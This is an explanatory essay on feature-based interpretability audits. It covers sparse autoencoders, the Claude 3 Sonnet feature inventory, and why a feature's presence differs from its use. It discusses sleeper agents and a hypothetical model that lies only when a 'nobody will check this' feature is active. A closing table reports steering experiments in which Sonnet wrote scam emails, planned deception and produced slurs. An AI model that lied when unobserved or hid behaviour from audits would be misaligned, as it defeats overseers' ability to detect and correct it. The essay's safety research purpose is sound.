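# Concept Presence and Concept Use in Feature-Based Safety Audits of Language Models

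## Feature inventories and their intended role in safety

In a feature-based safety audit, the auditor extracts a long list of the concepts that a language model represents, briefly describes each one, and looks for worrying ones, such as deception, weapons, or the model's own training. This list, called a feature inventory, is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies neural networks through their internal computations. An inventory provides fairly direct evidence about whether a concept is present in a model. Whether the model uses the concept, meaning that the representation affects what the model then computes or writes, is a separate question. Most of the problems with these audits come from this difference between presence and use.

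### Activations, features and superposition

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. One can picture this list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name.

Much of the field works from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in this space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the old example of word embeddings, the rows of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the row for "man" from the row for "king" and adding the row for "woman" gives the row for "queen", as though one direction represented gender and another royalty. Such a direction is called a feature, and it tends to be on when some recognisable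 property is at issue. When several features are on at once, the activation is their weighted sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is how strongly that feature is on. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and they do not commit to a definition.

A model can represent at most as many mutually perpendicular features as it has dimensions. In superposition, it represents more features than that by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if each feature is rarely active, and most features in language are (very little text concerns any one minor public figure, for example).

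Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network small enough to check by hand. The network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In one experiment, x had twenty features and h had room for five numbers. When features were often on, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it began to store extra ones in directions that were not perpendicular, at first in opposite pairs. A version without the ReLU never did this, because it could not remove the small amounts of noise that crowding produces.

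The neurons, the single positions in the row, often respond to several unrelated things, so an auditor cannot list the model's concepts by examining neurons one at a time. Someone first has to find the directions that correspond to concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes the list

The usual tool for building a feature inventory is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to express the language model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. The best-known inventory made this way comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), in which Anthropic researchers used activations from halfway through their company's Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use.

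The SAE has two steps. An encoder computes a strength for every feature i in the dictionary, fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ), where x is the activation, eᵢ a learned set of weights and cᵢ a learned constant. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is another learned constant. Training minimizes the average of |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)|dᵢ|. The first term penalizes differences between x̂ and x. The second penalizes every active feature, which drives most feature strengths to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the largest dictionary had 34 million. The reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the features failed to capture up to 35% of it.

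That formula has no term for meaning. Templeton and colleagues call the objective a proxy for their goal, interpretable features, and write that they have no ground truth to measure against.

Training produces a set of numbered directions, which researchers label afterwards. They usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. Feature 31164353 in the largest Sonnet dictionary is labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" because its top texts nearly all mention the bridge. To check such labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about a thousand activating passages per feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For the four features they examined closely, strong activations matched the label very well, but weak ones matched less well. The bridge feature, for example, activated weakly on other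 San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to test whether a feature activates every time its concept appears, and largely left that to future work. An auditor would want this test most, since a deception feature that misses half of all deceptions can't be relied on to detect them.

Later work is stricter about labels. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, treats a feature description as a hypothesis, and counts it as weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of activating examples. Tests on texts that resemble the concept without being instances of it provide stronger support. The survey also reports a comparison in which SAEs for models with randomised weights had aggregate interpretability scores similar to those for trained models in several settings. A good aggregate score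 is therefore weak evidence that the labels capture something the model learned.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet inventory

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features for "San Francisco" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2 |
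| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11 |

The last column shows feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one broad concept into several narrow ones. The number of entries under a heading therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose, and so would an audit's count of deception features.

The largest dictionary has about twelve million live features, far too many to read through, so the researchers searched for relevant ones, mostly by giving the model prompts on a topic and seeing which features activated. The resulting list of safety-relevant features, which they published, has about ninety entries under eleven headings, including bias, software exploits, weapons of mass destruction, deception, power-seeking, and the model's representation of itself. It includes features for recursively self-improving AI, engineering viruses to spread more easily, biding one's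 time, and villainous plots to take over the world. Under "Dangers of artificial intelligence," it also includes a feature for discussion of how AI must not harm humans and one for the computer game *Universal Paperclips*.

Some features have two labels, which don't always agree. The main text lists Feature 29589962 under "treacherous turns", an AI safety term for a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. The appendix describes the same feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". The texts that activate it most strongly concern a company that changes its conduct after an acquisition closes, a platform that introduces advertising after becoming dominant, and a prosecutor who need not keep a promise. Feature 25499719 is described as related to "the production of biological weapons" in one place and as "Discussion of the threat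 of biological weapons" in another. A reader would probably want to stop the model's release after seeing the first description, but might infer from the second only that the training data included news articles.

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the mere existence of such features, although they found that forcing some of them on changed the model's output to match the concepts those features represent.

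"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports that its feature inventory is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London when asked, but the paper found features for only about 60% of them. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the larger the dictionary had to be to include it. The paper estimates that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. This is a problem for safety because the concepts of interest may well be rare. The paper says it quite likely found too few features by orders of magnitude, and that extracting every feature in every layer by its method would quite likely take much more computing power than training the model did. A model can also represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, it can single out New York City by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with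 one for places in New York state.

Another limitation is that the SAEs were trained on text that contained no conversations in the human-and-assistant format people use with Claude. The researchers found it somewhat encouraging that the features still carried over well, even to images.

### The proposal to list everything

The reason for wanting a complete list predates these dictionaries. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate people. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by one of the same researchers, explains why ordinary testing cannot provide this confidence. Machine learning researchers normally estimate a model's expected performance over a distribution by averaging its results on many inputs of the kind it will meet. Olah wants to establish that "a model will never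 lie", which concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the test set. A model that lied only in one rare, untested situation could still have an excellent average.

Nobody can test a model on every possible input, but the hope is that auditors could examine every feature instead. If every activation is a combination of features, and the list of features is complete, then a statement that holds for each feature has implications for everything the model can do, including kinds of misbehaviour that no tester thought of. Elhage and colleagues describe this as having a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". Superposition hides these units, so they call any method that can enumerate the features a solution to superposition. They saw three ways to find one: build models without superposition, recover the feature directions from a finished model,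 or combine the two. Sparse autoencoders take the second approach.

The proposal's usual name, enumerative safety, was in print by 2023, when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used it and credited the idea to Elhage and colleagues. The paper defines the aim as a human-understandable explanation of a model's computations in terms of a complete list of its features, which it says would provide a guarantee against dangerous behaviours such as deception. It calls this "an ambitious dream". Olah is also cautious, calling the idea vague and highly speculative and saying there is a significant chance it won't work. He adds that the worry is perhaps only about "deliberate" failures, a notion he does not know how to capture.

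A complete list of features would make it easy to show that a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature. In a note in the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues write that this "isn't quite what we want", because a model that needs to represent the world will also represent unsavoury conduct. A model that can summarise a spy novel, for example, needs some representation of lying. Elhage and colleagues hope for a subtler claim, that none of the deceptive-behaviour features takes part in circuits X, Y and Z.

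A circuit is a set of features together with the weighted connections through which they produce an output. In an image model, for example, features for a dog's snout, fur and eyes in earlier layers feed a feature for a dog's head in a later one. Written out, the two claims look like this:

- There is no feature f such that f represents deceptive behaviour.
- For every feature f, if f represents deceptive behaviour, then f takes no part in circuits X, Y or Z.

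An inventory could settle the claim that no such feature exists if it were complete and correctly labeled. The claim about circuits would also require knowing how the features are connected. An auditor can use the inventory to decide which features to check, but it doesn't include their connections. The note also doesn't identify circuits X, Y and Z. They are presumably the ones that determine the model's responses to users and its actions on their behalf, but someone would have to find them and show that there are no others of the same kind.

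The Sonnet inventory cannot support a claim of this form because it covers a single layer and does not record connections between features. Templeton and colleagues similarly write that a truly satisfactory analysis would probably involve understanding the circuits in which the safety-relevant features participate. Attribution graphs were a later attempt to identify such circuits by tracing how features influence one another on a single prompt.

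### What remains of the programme in 2026

Some researchers still aim to understand models completely, but the field now has more alternatives to that goal than it once did. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort current research into six orientations. "Ambitious" interpretability works towards a complete mechanistic account of a model, while "pragmatic" interpretability aims at safety interventions and measures progress on proxy tasks. The other four study how models develop during training, what causes their behaviour over time, how far models can interpret themselves, and how to automate the research. They also identify false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of the whole approach.

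Sparse autoencoders were meant to produce a complete list of a model's features, but they are now mostly used for narrower purposes. Lamsiyah and colleagues sort these uses into describing representations, predicting or diagnosing outcomes, tracing dependencies, and editing behaviour or building systems. Their categories do not include guaranteeing that a behaviour will never occur.

Papers continue to present partial inventories of safety features. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) lists ten from layers 22 to 25 of a model, under names such as "Social Manipulation and Deception Detector", and tries to measure how much each contributes to safe behaviour. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025), a language model decides which features are relevant to safety from their written explanations alone. The model's instructions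 treat features for violence and features for refusing requests as equally relevant, so the resulting list mixes features for harm with features for preventing it. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) deliberately ignores written descriptions when selecting features, on the ground that automatic labelling is still too limited. Its method uses the selected features to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. The paper also reports that reading single features as explanations of behaviour "remains quite challenging".

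## Why one inventory fits both a safe and a dangerous model

One language model can be honest and another can lie even when both have the same features with the same labels, because what a model writes depends on how its later layers use those features.

### Four senses of "the model has this concept"

An auditor who reports that a model has a concept of deception could mean any of four things:

- The dictionary contains a feature with that label.
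- The feature is active on the text the model is processing now.
- A probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, can tell from them whether the concept applies.
- The representation affects what the model writes.

A concept is used only if it affects the output or the computation leading to it. The other senses are kinds of presence, and a concept can be present in any of them without being used. Nearly every feature in a large dictionary is inactive at any given moment, and even strong activation is a poor guide to influence. When Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. The feature for California was one of the five most influential but ranked 97th by activation. The researchers call the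 example somewhat cherry-picked.

A successful probe is hard to interpret. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that researchers have drawn several different conclusions from good results, and that the method supports some better than others. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* warns that a probe may have learned the task itself. Given enough labelled examples, a flexible classifier might learn to spot lies from activations that encode little more than the words in the text.

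### Innocent and worrying readings of a feature

Each of the three concepts that auditors most often look for has a harmless explanation as well as an alarming one.

| Feature | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The model recognises a lie in a novel or a scam email, or checks its own draft for falsehoods | The model registers that a statement is false and makes it anyway |
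| Weapons | The model summarises a news report, or recognises a dangerous request and refuses it | The model draws on the concept to write working instructions |
| The model's own training | The model answers a question about how developers train language models | The model recognises that it is in training or under test, and behaves better than it otherwise would |

Templeton and colleagues make a related distinction between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world. Summarising a spy novel takes only knowledge of lies. A model is capable of lying if some prompt or intervention would get it to lie. Whether it lies in the real world depends on the situations it meets there and how it responds. They are cautious about such features partly because researchers already knew that models can misbehave when they lack safety training or when someone jailbreaks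 them. They still think the discovery calls for at least a study of when the features activate.

Labels can also make features seem safer than they are. One Sonnet feature, labelled "Gender bias awareness", activates on discussions of gender imbalance in various professions, and an auditor might list it as a safeguard. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, Claude normally offered versions with "she" and versions with "he". When the researchers set the feature to five times its maximum activation, Claude chose "she" and explained that women have historically dominated nursing.

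### Three models with identical features

A small calculation shows how far apart two models with the same inventory can be. Suppose a model has drafted a sentence and must now either assert it or withdraw it. A middle layer has a feature for "this draft is false", whose activation a is 1 if the draft is false and 0 if it is true. The later layers compute a score for asserting the draft,

score = 1 + w·a

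where 1 is the base score and w is the weight of the feature on that score. The logistic function turns the score into a probability:

P(assert) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Now take three models that differ only in w, and give each of them a false draft, so that a = 1.

| Model | w | Score | Probability of asserting the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | −3 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
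| Lying | +3 | 4 | 0.98 |

All three models encode whether a draft is false. The candid model uses this information to withhold false drafts, the lying model uses it to assert them, and the indifferent model does not use it. All three assert a true draft with probability 0.73, so a test with only true drafts would not distinguish them either.

The weight acts after the layer under inspection, so the activations at that layer are identical in all three models. A sparse autoencoder trained on them would produce the same dictionary, and a labeller would write the same label. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls this a structural limitation of activation-based labels, which describe only the contexts in which a feature appears. The paper proposes instead examining a feature's direct interactions with the model's components, which in this example would mean looking up w, and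 checking the predicted effect by removing the feature.

An auditor who had only the inventory would have to flag all three models or none. Deleting the flagged feature could also do harm. It sets a to 0, which raises the candid model's probability of asserting the falsehood from 0.12 to 0.73 and lowers the lying model's only from 0.98 to 0.73.

### Whether a single feature can be dangerous

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a general version of this objection in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), where he criticised enumerative safety and wrote that "determining the dangerousness of a feature is a mis-specified problem". If a researcher visualises one channel of a network and sees something like a gun, the system might be dangerous, or it might just be able to recognise guns, as an airport scanner must.

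Charbel-Raphaël compares features to atoms, because the danger of individual atoms doesn't strongly predict the danger of the molecule they form. Caffeine and TNT, for example, both consist of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. He argues that the properties that worry people are high-level abilities such as hacking or situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of what it is and its circumstances. Situational awareness probably draws on ordinary features for the date, the model's location and its users' needs, and removing them would make the model less competitive. Some of the relevant thinking may also happen outside the network, as when a system looks up a recipe and follows it.

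The atoms analogy is mainly about combinations of features, which a later section covers. But the three models above differ only in one weight on one feature, so the problem arises even without complicated combinations. The analogy is also perhaps more useful to auditors than Charbel-Raphaël intended. Arms inspectors track uranium because some ingredients narrow down what a person could be building, and a weapons feature can likewise help an auditor decide where to look.

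In the comments, Richard Ngo replied that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough before it happens. Abram Demski agreed that this version of enumerative safety fails, but did not think this was much of an argument against interpretability in general. Neither defended judging features one at a time.

Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his own post and attached rough probabilities to its claims. He had been too confident that researchers could not enumerate features, because sparse autoencoders worked much better than he had expected, and he was now unsure (30–70%). He also withdrew the claim that auditing deception with interpretability was "out of reach", though he still thought auditing without it was much simpler. He still leaned towards his original doubt that a labelled list would make a model safer (70–90%), and quoted the Sonnet researchers' own remark about lies in support.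 In his view, finding a feature for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was not enough to audit a model for deception, since the model might use the feature only to recognise sycophancy, not to practise it.

### Whether an inventory of every layer would help

A defender of inventories could reasonably object that the three-model comparison is biased against them because it covers only one layer. Closer to the output, a model might have one feature for "about to assert this" and another for "about to withdraw this". On the false draft, the withdrawal feature would be on in the candid model and the assertion feature would be on in the lying one, so an auditor who inspected every layer would see the difference.

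This is correct, but the auditor would be relying on the activations for one prompt. The three inventories might still list the same labels, since each model asserts some drafts and withdraws others and so would use both features. A feature right next to the output also adds little to what the auditor could learn by reading the answer. The features "this draft is false" and "about to assert this" are more informative together. If both are on, the answer looks more like a lie than a mistake, which the text alone would not show.

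The model's behavior on untested inputs remains unknown. Imagine a fourth model in which w is −3 but changes to +3 when another feature, "nobody will check this", is also on. If that feature stays off throughout testing, the part of the network that reverses the weight has no effect, and the fourth model has the same activations as the candid model at every layer on every test prompt. When the feature first turns on for a false draft, the probability of asserting that draft rises from 0.12 to 0.98.

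Charbel-Raphaël makes the same point about sleeper agents, models that researchers train to misbehave only when a trigger appears. He argues that an autoencoder trained on text without the trigger would reveal no deception feature. In the original post, he also quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception before an opportunity arises, just as a factory cleaning robot need not have plans for a jungle. An inventory built from activations covers only the situations that produced those activations, unless someone also works out how the features connect. This weakens the case for enumerative safety, which appealed to people because it seemed to cover situations that testing could not reach.

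### Good labels in networks that have learned nothing

Most of the indifferent model's other features serve a function in its computation. But features can get good labels even in a network with random weights, where none of them serves a function.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions that had random weights. One version was fully re-randomized, another kept only the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent individual tokens), and a third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that its activations had no stable relation to the text.

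Heap and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer they studied, sampled 100 features from it, and had a large language model label them. The language model then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the right tokens were marked. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in small models. The randomised models predict text very badly, so their labels' high scores cannot be due to the features helping the model predict text. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure which a random network preserves or even amplifies, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

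The scores did not reflect one difference between the trained and randomised models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in randomised models they still responded to only one or a few. Critics in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, thought this explained the result, because "activates on this word" is the easiest kind of label to check. They pointed to a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. The researchers found many features for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", and others they could not interpret.

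Other comparisons have been mixed. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, used a different labelling test and gave the trained model a slightly higher score. Random models did better on its Targeted Probe Perturbation test, but Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, has since concluded that nobody should use that test to evaluate autoencoders. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reads features from a model's raw dimensions instead of using autoencoders. With random weights, its method found none of 175 features in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and eleven in Mistral 7B. An open-ended search of the three found one group, whose tokens included "widely", "itched" and "installed".

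Training does produce richer features, and an abstract label such as "treacherous turns" would probably not come out of a random network. But a feature for the word "bomb" easily could, and it would score well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found a similar weakness by randomising the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders with parts held at or near random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

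A feature's tendency to reappear when researchers repeat the training seems to be a better indicator of its use than its label score. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing features that nearly always reappeared damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many that almost never did. However, the unstable features were also active less often, and the concepts auditors care about may be rare. A feature's effect on predictions in general also doesn't show whether a deception feature makes a model more or less honest.

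### Represented and used information

Philosophers of cognitive science have long treated carrying information and using it as separate conditions on representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns conditions that they widely accept into tests for language models. She divides a model into an upstream part, which turns the input into an activation, and a downstream part, which turns the activation into an output. She then proposes three criteria for saying that the activations represent some property:

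- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe can predict it well enough.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task. The test is whether the output gets worse when researchers make the activation less informative about the property and leave everything else unchanged.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activation can be wrong about the property. The test is whether correcting it improves the output.

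A probe is enough for the information criterion. If Z is the property, h the activation and H a measure of uncertainty, the information that h carries about Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h). A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so an error well below H(Z) guarantees that h carries a good deal of information about Z, but not that downstream computation uses it.

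All three models in the example meet the information criterion. To test for use, Harding requires a change that leaves a probe less certain. Suppose the researcher sets a to 0.5, since setting it to 0 would signal a true draft. The candid model's probability of asserting the falsehood rises from 0.12 to 0.38, so it was using the information to tell the truth. The indifferent model's probability stays at 0.73, so it fails the test for use. The lying model's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.92, so it was using the information to mislead rather than to tell the truth.

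By this definition, whether a model "uses" a concept therefore depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper with closely related conditions for information and use, objects that task-specific criteria give less general explanations, and it sees no need for misrepresentation as a criterion. Its view may be right for a theory of representation, but an auditor needs to know what the model uses the concept for. A general statement that the model represents falsehood and uses the representation would fit the candid model and the lying one equally well.

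Auditors can also use the notion of misrepresentation to separate errors from lies. If the candid model's feature wrongly stays at 0 on a false draft, the model asserts the falsehood with probability 0.73, and correcting the feature to 1 lowers this probability to 0.12. The indifferent model also asserts the falsehood with probability 0.73, but its feature is already correctly at 1.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction using neuroscience. Researchers can decode from many parts of the visual system what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task did not require, and a probe's accuracy does not reliably track how much the model depends on the information the probe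 decodes.

Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The immediate disruption shows that the region matters to singing at that moment, but not what it contributes. Changing the falsehood feature alters the output of both the candid and the lying model, so the feature is causally relevant in both, but it has opposite roles in them. In the example, the sign of w shows which role the feature has. A feature in a real model acts through many later components, some of which compensate when researchers disable others, so its role is much harder to measure.

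## Tests of whether an active feature affects the output

Researchers commonly use four tests to check whether an active feature affects a language model's output. In ablation, activation patching and steering, they change the feature while the model runs and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. Attribution estimates the effect of such a change without making it.

The changes all have the same form. Suppose x is the model's activation at some layer, d is a feature's direction (an arrow of length 1), and a is how strongly the feature is on. The researcher replaces x with

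x′ = x + (c − a)d

and lets the later layers run as usual. The tests differ mainly in c, the feature's new strength.

| Test | Value of c | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0, as an estimate only | Roughly how much the feature favours one output over another on this prompt |
| Ablation | 0 | How the output on this prompt changes without the feature |
| Activation patching | The feature's strength on another prompt | How much of the difference between the two prompts' outputs runs through the feature |
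| Steering | Any value the researcher picks | What the feature can cause when someone forces it |

### Attribution

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher score makes the token more likely. To compute an attribution, the researcher picks two tokens, A and B, and finds the gradient of the difference between their scores. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each number in x, showing how fast the score difference would change if that number changed slightly. The attribution of feature i is then

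attributionᵢ = aᵢ (dᵢ · g), where g = ∇ₓ(logit_A − logit_B)

The dot product dᵢ · g is the change in the score difference per unit of the feature, and aᵢ is the number of units present. Take one feature that is strongly on and another that is barely on:

| Feature | Activation | Dot product with the gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, no effect | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak, with an effect | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

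The strongly active feature has no influence on the choice between A and B, although an auditor who sorted features by activation would rank it far above the weakly active one. The weakly active feature adds about 2 to the score difference, which multiplies the odds of A over B by e², or about 7.4.

Attributions also have a sign. On a false draft in the earlier example, the falsehood feature has an attribution of −3 in the candid model, 0 in the indifferent one and +3 in the lying one, so attribution distinguishes the three models even though they have the same inventory.

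Templeton and colleagues found a real case in which the sign matters. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet for instructions for making methamphetamine and computed attributions for "cannot", the word after "I" in its refusal. The top feature was a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Its label would worry most auditors, but on this prompt it pushed the model towards refusing.

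The researcher has to choose the tokens in advance. This is easy for a refusal that opens with "cannot" but much harder for a misleading argument that runs over several paragraphs, because no pair of tokens represents the whole argument.

Attribution can also be wrong about the pair it does measure, because it assumes that the effect of a tiny change in the feature scales linearly. Suppose the feature's activation a is 2 and the later layers add 4·min(a, 1) to the score difference. Slightly reducing a would not change the score difference, so the gradient and the attribution are both 0, but removing the feature would lower the score difference by 4.

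### Ablation

In ablation, the researcher sets the feature to zero at one token position, reruns the later layers, and records the new score difference. Because this does not rely on a linear approximation, it captures the full effect of the feature at that position, including effects that level off or appear only past some threshold. However, each active feature at each position needs its own run, which takes more compute. Templeton and colleagues therefore often used attribution to decide which features to ablate.

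In two case studies, every active feature was ablated. The size of the ablation effect had a correlation of about 0.8 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation. This suggests that attribution is a good shortcut for ablating each feature, though the evidence comes from only two prompts.

In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone right now, and the text ends with "John feels". The researchers compared the model's scores for "sad" and "happy" as the next word. The top two features by both attribution and ablation were one for people wanting time to themselves and one for sadness. The model seems to have partly inferred John's mood by the middle layer while still using what he said. The most active features, excluding those that respond to the start of any text, included the same one for wanting to be alone, but the next two were for the "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone".

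### The Kobe Bryant example

The other prompt is about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A person would go from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, then to California, then to Sacramento. Templeton and colleagues compared the model's scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany", its most likely alternative among single-token capitals.

The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Attribution picked out the same five in a slightly different order. Activation would have been a poor way to find them:

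| Feature | Rank by activation |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles Lakers | 70th |
| California | 97th |
| Los Angeles | 162nd |

An auditor who read the labels of the fifty most active features would have missed all three. Attribution predicted ablation effects much better than activation did. Of the ten features with the largest ablation effects, eight were among the ten with the highest attributions, and three were among the ten most active.

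These features might have mattered only because the sentence was about basketball in Los Angeles. To check, the researchers asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, for which the answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as one would expect if the model uses them to find the state.

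The researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked" because other runs gave less clear results. With other comparison tokens, attribution and ablation sometimes identified features broadly related to trivia questions or geography. The researchers suspect that these features make the model continue with a city name rather than a true but pointless statement. On some other prompts, the influential features mostly reflected the input or output rather than intermediate steps. The researchers guess that the model did the relevant work before or after the one layer they studied. An auditor who ablates features in one layer and finds no sign of scheming could likewise have missed relevant work in other layers. Attribution graphs are partly intended to address this problem by covering many layers at once.

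### Activation patching

Setting a feature to zero may give it an unusual value if it is nearly always active when a certain topic comes up. Activation patching instead uses a value from another prompt. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a base prompt and copies in some or all of the saved activations. If the answer moves towards the source prompt's answer, the copied activations affected the output.

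In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) copy activations from the run of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on one film review into its run on another (the base review). The reviews differ in one adjective and one verb, and lead the model to answer "great" or "terrible". Copying a whole layer moves the answer exactly as far as swapping the reviews does, since all information about the review has to pass through that layer. Copying an early layer's activation at just one of the two words moves the answer about half as far, because the activation at the other word still comes from the base review.

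Researchers often want to copy a single direction instead of the whole activation, and a popular method trains the direction so that copying it produces the source prompt's answer. At the last step before the output, the direction it found moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation did. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. If one direction contributes 3 and the whole contributes 1, the rest must contribute about −2, and copying the direction alone leaves out this opposing effect.

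Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they trained the direction to match the network's own effect, most of the excess went away. Trained directions also score a median of two to three times as much as the whole activation on CausalGym, a published benchmark that ranks such methods by the size of their effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that a larger effect from a learned direction is not, by itself, stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept.

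Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a worse case, in which a patch works through a pathway that the model normally leaves dormant. It takes two directions:

- A disconnected direction has different values on the two prompts, but the later layers ignore it.
- A dormant direction would change the output if it moved, but it has the same value on both prompts.

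In a simple example, the disconnected direction has a value of 0 on the base prompt and 4 on the source prompt, and the dormant direction has a value of 0 on both. Copying the value of either direction alone doesn't change the output. But suppose a researcher copies the value along the direction halfway between them, d = (1/√2, 1/√2). The prompts differ by 4/√2 along d, so the patch adds (4/√2)d = (2, 2) to the base activation. This moves the dormant direction to 2, a value it has on neither prompt, and the output changes. The researcher could easily conclude that the model stores the concept along d, although the model didn't use d on either prompt.

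Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation in a 2024 reply. Without settling that dispute, researchers can check a result by also copying the whole activation. In the example above, this returns the dormant direction to 0 and leaves the output unchanged. If copying part of an activation has a large effect but copying all of it has none, the partial effect is suspect, but not necessarily an illusion, because two real effects can cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz found learned directions with apparent effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

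This problem affects sparse autoencoders less because their training does not reward effects on the output. But an auditor who tests thousands of features and reports the one with the largest effect may reintroduce some of the problem.

### Steering and the clamping experiments

In steering, the researcher sets a feature to a chosen strength and reads what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They clamped (fixed) one feature in the reconstruction at every token position, left the error unchanged, and ran the later layers on the result. They measured the feature's strength in multiples of its highest observed activation in the autoencoder's training data.

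| Feature | Clamped to | What Claude 3 Sonnet wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 times its maximum | A C program that copies a string into a space one byte too short and never frees the memory |
| Secrecy | 5 times | A plan, in its scratchpad, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Scam emails | 10 times | An urgent request for $1,000,000, where it would normally refuse |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 times | Racist abuse alternating with attacks on itself for writing it |
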